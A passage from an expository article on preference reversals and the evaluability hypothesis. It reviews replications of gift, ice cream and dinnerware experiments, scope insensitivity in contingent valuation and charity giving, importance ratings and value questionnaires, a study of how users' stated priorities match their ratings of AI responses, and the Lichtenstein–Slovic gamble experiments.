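Replications have confirmed the separate-evaluation results more consistently than the joint ones. The gift experiment has had the largest test, in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with participants from 36 countries and territories. Only about half of the original findings held up, and the median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

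The gift result was one of the exceptions. Among 7,646 participants in *Many Labs 2*, the average generosity rating was 5.50 for the giver of the scarf and 4.61 for the giver of the coat. The effect size was 0.78, slightly larger than the original 0.69. The experiment confirms that the cheaper gift can seem more generous in separate evaluation, but it didn't test whether that judgment reverses in joint evaluation, because no participant saw both gifts.

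Vonasch and colleagues tested both modes for ice cream and dinnerware, with 403 participants. All the effects below are in the direction Hsee predicted:

| Experiment | How participants saw the options | Original effect | Replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | Alone | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | Alone | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Ice cream | Side by side | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | Alone | 0.97 | 0.76 |
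| Dinnerware | Side by side | 0.37 | 0.09 |

For options seen side by side, the replication used a version of d based on the difference between each person's two answers, so these effects are only roughly comparable with the originals. The last effect is small and may be zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.23). Participants who saw only one set of dinnerware clearly paid more if it was the smaller, intact set, but those who saw both sets didn't clearly pay more for the larger one.

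A member of the team that repeated the ice cream and dinnerware experiments suggested that these results may count against the proposed mechanism, in a talk at the SIPS conference on psychological research titled *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). The worry is reasonable because, if comparison makes the hard attribute easy to judge, people who see both sets of dinnerware should notice the seven extra intact pieces in one set and pay more for that set.

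However, the hypothesis only requires the hard attribute to gain weight in joint evaluation, and the large preference for the intact set nearly vanished when people saw both. A full reversal also requires H to be greater than E. A buyer might reasonably see little value in six cups with one saucer, especially if they have to throw away nine broken pieces, in which case the larger set would not be better in every way. The dinnerware evidence therefore supports the shift between modes more strongly than the complete reversal.

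Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study as part of a survey of 896 Americans. Their results supported the prediction that people give experience more weight relative to grades when they see both candidates.

Complete reversals still appear in recent work. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 participants all gave the same type of answer, rating how likely they were to buy candy from students who were closer to or farther from a sales goal. Participants who saw both students favored the one farther from the goal (5.90 against 4.73, p < .001), while those who saw only one gave higher ratings when that student was closer to it (5.78 against 5.33, p = .04).

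### What people want and what they think they should want

The first published reversal between joint and separate evaluation appeared in a 1992 study of fairness by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbor over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated the acceptability of settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

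Under the evaluability hypothesis, the participant's own payment is the attribute that is hard to evaluate. Without a comparison, people don't know whether $600 is a good settlement, but they can easily see that the neighbor is getting more. In 1998, Bazerman and two other colleagues suggested a different explanation, that people *want* equal treatment but think they *should* take the larger payment. In their account, people are freer to follow what they want in separate evaluation, while a direct comparison makes it harder to justify giving up $100.

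Hsee and colleagues find this explanation appealing for conflicts between money and fairness, but doubt that it works more generally. It is hard to say in advance whether an employer "should" consider grades or programming experience. The explanation also gives no reason why learning the range of distortion figures would remove a reversal.

The want/should explanation, however, may fit some of the fairness studies better. Bazerman and colleagues found similar reversals when business students considered job offers that differed in salary and fairness. These students presumably knew roughly what salaries were normal. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that comparing offers may have made salaries even easier to judge. That may be true, but it makes the evaluability hypothesis harder to test, since comparison could make almost any attribute a little easier to judge.

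According to research reviewed in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people also take longer in joint evaluation, and they rely less on feeling and more on quantities. This fits the want/should explanation, but people would also rely more on quantities if comparison made the quantities easier to judge.

Hsee mentions a third possibility, that people may value each extra dollar less as the total grows. This explanation doesn't depend on ignorance or on a conflict between motives. Suppose the value of a payment is its square root. Someone who sees only one settlement values it at 24.5 if it pays $600 and at 22.4 if it pays $500, a difference of 2.1. Someone who sees both may judge the extra $100 directly and value it at 10, the square root of 100. The same $100 then counts for almost five times as much in joint evaluation. Inequality doesn't gain weight in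 this way, because people compare the neighbor's extra $200 with zero in both modes.

Researchers could test these explanations by telling people who see one settlement what similar disputes usually pay. If the reversal shrank, as it did with the compact disc players, the result would favor evaluability. If it persisted, one of the other two explanations would be more likely. Hsee and colleagues left the question open and thought there might be more than one cause.

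### Explanations based on the type of answer

Psychologists already had two well-known explanations for preference reversals, but both concern the type of answer people give. According to the *compatibility principle*, people give an attribute more weight when it matches the response scale. For example, a gamble's payoff matters more when people price the gamble than when they choose between gambles. This can explain why people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but set a higher selling price on the unlikely large one.

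The *prominence principle* holds that the most important attribute gets more weight in a choice than in a *matching* task, where people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic tested this in 1988 with two candidates for an engineering job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A. But when one score was missing, the numbers people filled in usually implied that they preferred B.

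Neither principle explains the salaries in the programmer study or the prices of the compact disc players, because participants gave the same type of answer in both modes. The prominence principle could be broadened to say that the most important attribute gets more weight whenever people compare options. This would fit the dictionary and programmer results, but it would not explain why learning the range removed one reversal or why learning the meaning of a warranty rating created another, unless the information also changed how important the attributes seemed. It fits the ice cream results even less well, because they involve no real trade-off between attributes.

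The evaluability hypothesis doesn't explain every preference reversal. In 1997, Nowlis and Simonson showed people several products at once and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. Choosers favored cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while raters favored better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups evaluated the products jointly, so evaluation mode can't explain the difference. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 didn't reduce it, probably because they already had a fair idea of the prices. Nowlis and Simonson explained the difference with a version of compatibility, in which attributes that are easy to compare, like price, matter more in choices than in ratings.

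Reversals with gambles are harder to classify, because the classic experiments usually changed both the evaluation mode (joint or separate) and the type of answer (a choice or a price). People who choose between two gambles have to look at both, but people who set a selling price usually concentrate on one. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear* (2004) reports two experiments that separated the mode from the type of answer. Whether they were choosing or pricing, people preferred the riskier gambles when they considered them one at a time and the safer ones when they considered them in pairs. The classic reversal disappeared once the mode was held constant, which suggests that the change in mode had caused it.

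But *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports the opposite result. Making bets easier to compare while people priced them did not make reversals less common, which is hard to explain if a lack of comparison causes them. The cause of the gamble reversals is therefore still disputed.

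## Survey questions about amounts and about importance

Surveys about public policy often describe one program and ask for one answer. Like the student who saw a single dictionary, a respondent may have no idea whether the amount in the question is large. If evaluability works as Hsee proposed, such surveys should produce scope insensitivity, with people giving much the same answer for very different amounts.

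Most of the evidence comes from *contingent valuation*, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as a clean lake or the survival of a species. Researchers can use it to put a price on environmental damage. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, asked a national sample of American households what they would pay to prevent a similar spill.

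### The oil-pond survey

Exxon expected a damage claim based on a survey of this kind, and hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. One of the group's experiments became the best-known example of scope insensitivity. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed shoppers in two malls about migrating birds that mistake uncovered oil ponds for water and drown. Nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths. Each shopper learned that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and said how much they would pay for them:

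| Birds saved each year | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean answer by 10% and didn't change the median. None of the differences was statistically significant. The answers varied so widely that the true difference in means between the smallest and largest programs could plausibly have been between about −$21 and +$37. Even a $37 difference would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

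Each shopper saw only one number, and few people know how many migrating birds die in a normal year, so the shoppers would have struggled to say whether 20,000 deaths was a lot.

*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) notes that the questionnaire also described the three amounts as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. These labels may have made the amounts harder to tell apart. If 200,000 birds are about 2% of the population, 2,000 birds are about 0.02%. Both are close to 0%, so a shopper who went by the percentage would have thought every version of the program was small.

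Exxon had an obvious interest in the result. Kevin Boyle, an economist on the team, later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

### Ignorance or feeling

The shoppers may also have based their answers on feeling. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that the question makes people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers. They then decide how much to pay based on how bad that image makes them feel, and the image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000.

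In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich distinguish *valuation by feeling* from *valuation by calculation*. People who relied on feeling responded to the difference between nothing and something but hardly responded to further increases, while people who calculated responded more evenly to each increase. *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment* (Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues, 2015) summarizes one of the experiments, in which the number of endangered pandas had less effect on donations when the description of the pandas was emotionally rich.

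People's answers vary less with the number of birds saved when they can't judge the number, or when they are responding to their feelings about one suffering bird. Telling them how many birds similar programs save should help with the first problem, but much less with the second.

The two causes can also work together. Kahneman and colleagues, citing Hsee's work, expect people to neglect an amount completely only when it is hard to interpret. When people judge several amounts in a row, they start to notice the amounts and can compare them. In one such experiment, people judged problems like a 50% decline in a dolphin population. The species and the size of the decline varied between problems, and the size of the decline affected both their ratings of importance and the money they assigned.

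However, a larger decline raised the answers by the same amount whether the species was popular or not. If people care about how much they stand to lose, losing half the dolphins should raise their answers more than losing half of a species they barely like. The participants seem to have treated the decline as one more bad feature to add to the total. People can therefore respond to an amount without sensibly combining it with how much they value the thing being measured.

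Pham and colleagues offer another explanation, that feelings are better suited to ranking things than to measuring them. They argue that feelings evolved for decisions like whether to fight or flee, which depend more on whether the animal is a lion or a warthog than on whether there are one or two of them. On this account, people who rely on feeling might still respond to an amount if they could compare it with another.

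### Lives saved and administration costs

Charities give a cleaner test, because a researcher can state how many lives a donation saves. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* reports four online studies of Americans. In the first, 94 people considered one or both of two charities. For every $1,000 donated, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two. Participants said how much they would hypothetically give, on a scale from $100 to $500:

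| | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A: 5 lives, $600 on administration | $156 | $310 |
| Charity B: 2 lives, $50 on administration | $254 | $102 |

The preference was statistically significant in both modes, but in opposite directions. People who saw both charities could give at most $500 in total, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but this limit can't explain the reversal.

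The second study, with 201 people, included two charities that both spent $50 on administration. One saved five lives and the other saved two. People who saw only one charity offered similar amounts, $284 for five lives and $316 for two. People who saw both offered $358 for five lives and $60 for two. The first result shows scope insensitivity even when the charities differed only in lives saved, and it disappeared when people could compare them. Each group had only about 28 members, so a modest preference for saving five lives could have gone undetected among people who saw one charity.

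This study also examined why people care about overhead. Low overhead still mattered when people could compare the numbers of lives saved, which suggests that it is not only a proxy for doing a lot of good. When people compared a charity that saved five lives with the low-overhead charity that saved two, their donations to the charity that saved five fell from $358 to $241 as its administration costs rose from $50 to $900. People may dislike paying for administration, or they may take high costs as a sign of waste or corruption. According to the article, donors who favor low overhead may be expressing their values correctly.

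In the fourth study, 143 people read about a single charity that saved two lives. Some read that "2 lives are saved" and offered $287 on average. Others read that it saved two lives out of every ten at risk, and offered $224 (p = .031). The article concludes that a proportion is easier to evaluate than a bare number because it comes with a reference point.

That seems right, but information can make an amount easier to evaluate without making the evaluation more accurate. To judge cost-effectiveness, a donor needs to know how many lives other charities save with $1,000, and the number of people at risk doesn't show this. The donors may have used the wrong reference point, judging the two lives against the ten at risk as Hsee's students judged ice cream against its cup.

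The reversal has held up reasonably well. With environmental charities that prevented 500 or 200 tons of carbon dioxide emissions, people who saw one charity still gave more to the one with low overhead, but those who saw both showed no clear preference. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain. For charities that saved human lives, people who saw both gave £65 to the more effective one and £35 to the other. People who saw only one gave £65 if it was the more effective charity and £79 if it was the other, a difference that is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The results for charities that saved animals were in the same direction but weaker. Spiteri's evidence is stronger for the preference among people who saw both options, whereas the evidence in the dinnerware replication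 was stronger for the preference among people who saw one.

### How much sensitivity is enough?

Kahneman and colleagues consider inadequate sensitivity to amounts inevitable in surveys like the one about birds. Many contingent valuation researchers disagree. Carson accepts that scope insensitivity occurs, but argues that researchers can generally avoid it by designing, testing and administering their surveys carefully. He counted more than 30 tests for it that compared separate samples, although critics had claimed that hardly anyone besides Kahneman and Exxon's researchers had tested for it. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) report in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* that many of the thousands of contingent valuation studies have found people willing to pay more for larger amounts.

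According to Carson, the failures arose mostly because respondents were valuing something other than what the researchers intended. A respondent may doubt that the government can deliver a large program, and so offer no more for it than for a small one. Someone asked to pay for a habitat to protect two endangered species may reason that it will also protect the other three that live there. These respondents may still be able to judge the amount perfectly well.

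Carson and a colleague also reanalyzed an Exxon-funded survey about protecting wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The original test found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect each area, but it ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson and his colleague took the order into account, payments rose with acreage (p = .01). People in the same survey would pay $79 to protect all 57 areas and $29 to protect a single area with about a tenth of the land.

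In another Exxon-funded study, 87 people thought aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire. Their mean offers were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the means rose from $54 to $62 to $88. Two people's answers were enough to hide this pattern, but a researcher can also create a pattern by removing answers after seeing them. Carson concedes that the original bird survey probably counts as evidence of insensitivity, if one trusts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

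Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as being sensitive to amount. Researchers usually test whether people would pay more for a larger amount, but critics ask whether the increase is large enough. In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, recommended that surveys include a test of scope. The panel later explained that a survey is unreliable if its results are "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage, but this wording doesn't specify how responsive plausible results would be.

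Lopes and Kipperberg describe a more recent approach based on the *scope elasticity*, which is the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1% change in the amount. For large changes, it can be calculated as:

scope elasticity = ln(larger payment / smaller payment) / ln(larger amount / smaller amount)

An elasticity of 1 means that people pay twice as much for twice the amount. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount has to quadruple before the payment doubles, and at 0 the payment never changes. The formula gives these values for the bird survey, the wilderness survey and two safety studies that Kahneman and colleagues cite:

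| What people valued | Amount multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Reducing a risk from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Preventing road injuries | 3 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Protecting wilderness | about 10 | 2.8 | 0.44 |

Some researchers accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have proposed a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. The last three studies in the table would pass at 0.2, but none would pass at 0.5, so researchers on either side can cite the same evidence.

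People may truly value each extra unit less than the one before, so economic theory doesn't settle the matter. In a study of habitat for giant pandas, people were willing to pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were already 200. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that diminishing value explains the flat answers in general, because it would mean, for instance, that cleaning up a few of Ontario's polluted lakes would satisfy most of the public's demand for clean ones.

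Critics have proposed a stricter requirement, the *adding-up test*. The amount people would pay for a whole program should equal what they would pay for one part, plus what they would pay for the rest if they already had that part. Researchers still disagree about how to run and interpret this test. For example, Whitehead (2024) answered critics who had accused him of a dozen mistakes in his comments on one adding-up study.

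Side-by-side questions can help to show whether people ignore an amount because they can't judge it or because they don't value a larger one more. If donors saw no extra value in saving five lives rather than two, comparing the charities should have made no difference, but it made a very large one. A weakness of these questions is that respondents can also take the two different numbers as a hint that they should react to the difference.

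One of the 13 explanations for scope insensitivity that Lopes and Kipperberg collected is that some people lack experience with the thing they are valuing. People who use an environmental good, and so know it better, are more likely to respond to its amount. Evaluability predicts this, but users may also respond more because they care more about the good.

### Importance depends on the range

An importance rating leaves out amounts. Suppose Ana is choosing an apartment and cares only about the rent and the length of her commute. She would pay exactly $10 more a month for each minute off the commute. Which of the two attributes is more important to her?

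That depends on the apartments. If rents run from $1,000 to $1,200 and commutes from 20 to 30 minutes, the difference between the best and worst rent is worth $200 a month to Ana, and the difference between the best and worst commute is worth $100, so rent is twice as important. If commutes run from 20 to 80 minutes instead, the difference between the best and worst commute is worth $600, and the commute is three times as important as rent, even though what Ana wants hasn't changed.

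When each unit of an attribute is worth the same, the general rule is:

importance of an attribute = value of one unit × range of the attribute

If an interviewer asks Ana how important each attribute is without giving a range, she has to assume one. Suppose she is thinking of the short commutes and says rent is twice as important as commute time. A system that applies this answer to commutes of 20 to 80 minutes will infer that saving 60 minutes is worth only $100 to her, or $1.67 a minute instead of $10. It will then recommend cheap apartments far from her work, even though her answer was honest and correct for the apartments she had in mind.

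Ana, unlike the students who rated Jane's exam score, can judge any rent or commute without knowing the range. But the question about importance has no definite answer until somebody specifies a range.

Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, have long warned against asking how important an attribute such as rent is without specifying its range. Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), treats this as a common and serious mistake. Mentioning the range may not be enough to fix it. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), tested whether people change their importance weights when the range changes, and found that they adjust them too little. People may answer partly from a general idea of how important the attribute is, whatever options they face. Swing weighting builds the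 range into the question by asking people to value the move from an attribute's worst level to its best.

Importance ratings can also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In the study of cyanide fishing and multiple myeloma by Kahneman and colleagues, 100 museum visitors judged one problem and then the other. The average importance rating for myeloma was 3.24 when people judged it first and 4.26 when they judged it after cyanide fishing. The ratings for cyanide fishing hardly changed, at 3.78 and 3.62.

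Importance ratings can still reflect what a population cares about. In an earlier study of 37 public issues, Kahneman and Ritov asked some people how important each problem was and others how much they would pay toward a solution. The two groups' average answers ranked the issues similarly, with a correlation of 0.76 between the rankings. This result provides little evidence about whether importance ratings predict what any one person will choose.

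### Value questionnaires

Importance ratings are also a standard way of measuring people's values. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed some of the most widely used questionnaires, including the *Schwartz Value Survey*. Respondents rate how important each of several dozen values, such as freedom and social order, is as a guiding principle in their lives. The scale runs from −1, for values they oppose, to 7, for values of supreme importance. The survey gives no range for freedom, just as the question to Ana gave none for rent, so one person may be thinking of political prisoners and another of flexible working hours.

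Most people also think most of the listed values are important, so their ratings cluster near the top of the scale (a *ceiling effect*). This makes it hard to tell which values matter most to them.

Ranking, which the psychologist Milton Rokeach used in an older questionnaire, avoids this because a person can put only one value first. But a ranking doesn't show how far the first value is ahead of the second, and it forces people to order values they hold equally. Pham and colleagues found that people preferred to rank things on qualities they judge by feeling, such as how tasty a dish looks, and to rate them on qualities they judge by thinking, such as how easy it is to prepare. If people judge their values mostly by feeling, this supports ranking, although the food experiments did not involve value questionnaires.

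Schwartz's usual remedy is to keep the ratings but subtract each person's average from each of their answers. This corrects for some people's habit of giving high numbers to everything. It also removes real differences, since a person who cares deeply about every value and a person who cares little about any of them can end up with the same corrected scores.

Some researchers also divide the corrected scores by the spread of the person's answers. Suppose one person rates honesty, creativity and brevity at 95, 90 and 85 out of 100, and another rates them at 90, 50 and 10. After both corrections, the two have identical scores. The scores still rank honesty first and brevity last, but they no longer show that the first person rated all three almost equally.

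### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Many AI assistants let users describe what they want, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "concise". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how well such statements match people's ratings of actual responses. They analyzed data on 1,396 participants from 35 countries in PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023.

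The participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. Chen and colleagues analyzed seven of these attributes. The participants then held a median of six conversations with AI models. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

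The importance ratings show a ceiling effect. The average rating was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for being factual and informative, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same rating. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected for each person's average and spread, which excluded those 33 people from the analyses that used relative importance.

They then checked whether these priorities matched the ratings of responses. This required a measure of each attribute, and they tried several. The simplest were *text measures*, which a computer can calculate from the words of a response. For example, they counted numbers and capitalized words to measure how factual and informative a response was, and phrases that express caution to measure how safe it was.

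Stated priorities did not predict how much weight people gave to the text measures. When an attribute's text measure rose by one standard deviation, ratings rose by an average of only 0.09 points more for people who gave that attribute one standard deviation more relative importance. This difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = .30).

For another measure, Chen and colleagues used scores from other participants, who had rated their favorite response in each conversation on each attribute. They averaged these scores to give each model a profile, such as strong on creativity but weaker on safety. With this measure, the corresponding figure was 0.93 points, clearly above zero. People who put more weight on creativity gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The relationship disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with models' scores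 on a different attribute, so the result doesn't just reflect a general liking for good models.

Most of the text measures were poor, which probably explains much of the contrast. For instance, the count of numbers and capitalized words was barely related to whether people found a response factual and informative, so someone could care about facts without preferring responses that score high on this count. The relationship with the profiles was real but small, less than one point on a 100-point scale.

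An answer's length was more strongly associated with its rating than any other feature the researchers measured, although the survey had not included a question about length. Among answers to the same message, a typical increase in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the answer. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so some may have rated them higher because they took length as a sign of information.

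The researchers could tell who cared about length from the comments participants could write in their own words after each conversation, but not from their relative priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. They searched for these requests with automated rules that missed about four in five, so the figures describe only the people who asked most explicitly.

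Unlike the importance ratings, the written requests are about a concrete attribute, and people make them after reading a response. Both differences could matter here. Someone who asks for a "shorter" response means shorter than the one they have just read, whereas someone who rates the importance of helpfulness before seeing any responses has to imagine what a more or less helpful one would be like.

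None of this information helped much in predicting individuals' preferences. A model that treated everyone alike correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding written requests and comments from a person's other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770. A better model of what people in general prefer raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

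Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, particularly in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's preferences well. Longer histories might make personal information more useful.

Chen and colleagues did not test evaluability. They compare four explanations for the weak link between priorities and ratings, and think that several may be true at once:

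- People may have limited insight into what drives their ratings.
- The text measures may not match what people mean by words like "factual".
- The profiles may have done better partly because they average many people's judgments, or because they reflect a model's general quality.
- What people want may depend on the request. Length, for instance, mattered more in conversations about controversial topics.

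How much the responses vary on an attribute may also matter. A person can sincerely rate the importance of safety at 95 out of 100 and still give four responses very different scores, if all four are safe but differ in other ways. When responses vary little on an attribute, people who care about it a lot and people who care only a little will give similar ratings, and a researcher will struggle to tell them apart.

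Evaluability could add to the gap if people find a response's accuracy harder to judge than its length. Researchers could test this by giving only some raters a fact-check of each response. If the raters with the fact-check gave accuracy more weight, especially those who had said it was important to them, evaluability would explain part of the gap. If the fact-check made no difference to the ratings, another explanation would be more likely.

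## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

Anyone who measures how much a person values accuracy assumes that the person already values it by some definite amount. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. Some think people *construct* many of their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Others think people *discover* their preferences through experience, so their early answers are confused and their later ones are more consistent. Still others think people have stable, *inherent* preferences that their answers reflect imperfectly.

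### The bets experiment

The case for construction began with gambling. In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on gambles depended mostly on the amounts of money. This suggested that people might choose one bet and put a higher price on another. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

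- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Risky bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount. The safe bet is worth 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the risky bet is worth 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, one safe and one risky, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but put the higher price on the risky bet 88% of the time. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students put a higher price on the risky one.

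In a second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet instead of a selling price. In a third, 14 students received long individual instructions and played the bets for real money. The proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report imply that prices contradicted choices this often:

| Experiment | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the risky bet |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
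| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless mistakes can't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, but the model could not produce such a lopsided pattern. The students weren't indifferent either. In the first experiment, students who chose the safe bet but then put a higher price on the risky one had rated the strength of their preference at 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 4, about the same as the 3.06 rating when the price agreed with the choice.

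Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, but not by enough. The $4 prize needs almost no adjustment because the student will almost certainly win it, but the $16 prize needs a large one. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The relative size of the prizes predicted which bet got the higher price (a correlation of 0.55) but not which bet people chose (−0.03). The difference in possible losses predicted choices (0.82) but not prices.

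Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a person prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the risky one at $7. An experimenter can sell them the risky bet for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The person now has no bet and $3 less than before, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call this a *money pump*.

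Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after learning about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting their original answers reflected their true feelings.

### Why researchers concluded that people construct preferences

The effect also occurred outside student samples. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. According to Slovic, 87% of those who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher selling price on the risky one.

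A 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether preference reversals came from circular choices or from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. People chose between each bet and an amount of cash between the two prices they had set for the bets. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. The rest came from the mismatch, and nearly two thirds of all reversals came only from overpricing the risky bet. A person might price that bet at $7 but choose $5 in cash over it.

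Slovic warns against concluding that the choices were right and the prices wrong, because "overpricing" only means that the price is higher than the person's choices imply. Someone who trusted prices more could equally say that people choose the risky bet too rarely.

Slovic thinks people have no master list of preferences for important, complex or unfamiliar decisions. They might instead rely on the most important attribute, adjust a convenient number or look for a reason they can defend. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, develops this idea. They argue that people choose a strategy that saves effort but is still accurate enough, so they may ignore minor attributes when short of time. Different strategies can lead the same person to different answers.

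Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a more detailed mechanism, *query theory*, in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). Under this theory, people value an object by asking themselves a series of questions, and the first ones bring more to mind. Someone selling a mug first thinks of reasons to keep it, while someone choosing between the mug and money first thinks of reasons to take the money. This could explain why owners usually demand more for an object than others would give up to get it. When the researchers had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared.

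Constructing a preference can be reasonable when the context carries useful information, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue. But this doesn't seem to justify the results with bets, because everyone knew the exact odds and payoffs before choosing or setting a price.

### Preferences that people discover

These results were a bigger problem for economists than for psychologists, because economic theories assume that people have consistent preferences. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version of the experiment, which they openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible objections and explanations, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They used real incentives, let participants say that they were indifferent and checked whether participants were bargaining when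 they named a selling price, but the reversals persisted.

The effect also persisted when other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participant.

Plott later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in a 1996 chapter on rational behavior in markets. He suggested that people facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively and somewhat randomly at first. With practice, feedback and real incentives, they learn to understand the task and their choices begin to reflect stable preferences. In this view, the students in the bets experiment had preferences, but the experiment tried to measure them too early, in a single round of choosing and pricing.

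The best evidence for this comes from experiments with repeated trading. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, examined incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets. Slovic credits them, and an earlier study by Chu and Chu, with finally eliminating preference reversals in markets that had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Grether and Cox made reversals less frequent.

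People can stop contradicting themselves without discovering what they want. Someone who chooses a safe bet over a risky one but puts a higher price on the risky one can be used as a money pump, losing money repeatedly through a series of trades. They can stop the losses by lowering their price for the risky bet or by choosing it more often. Either change would make their answers consistent, but neither would show which original answer was closer to what they wanted.

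The hypothesis also requires that people have opportunities to learn. A person who buys lunch every day gets plenty of feedback, but few people choose a career or a treatment for a serious illness often enough to learn from repetition.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked whether consistent answers are good evidence of an underlying preference. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

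The digits were an *anchor*, a number that people consider before giving their own and that then influences their answer. These are the average prices for four of the products:

| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

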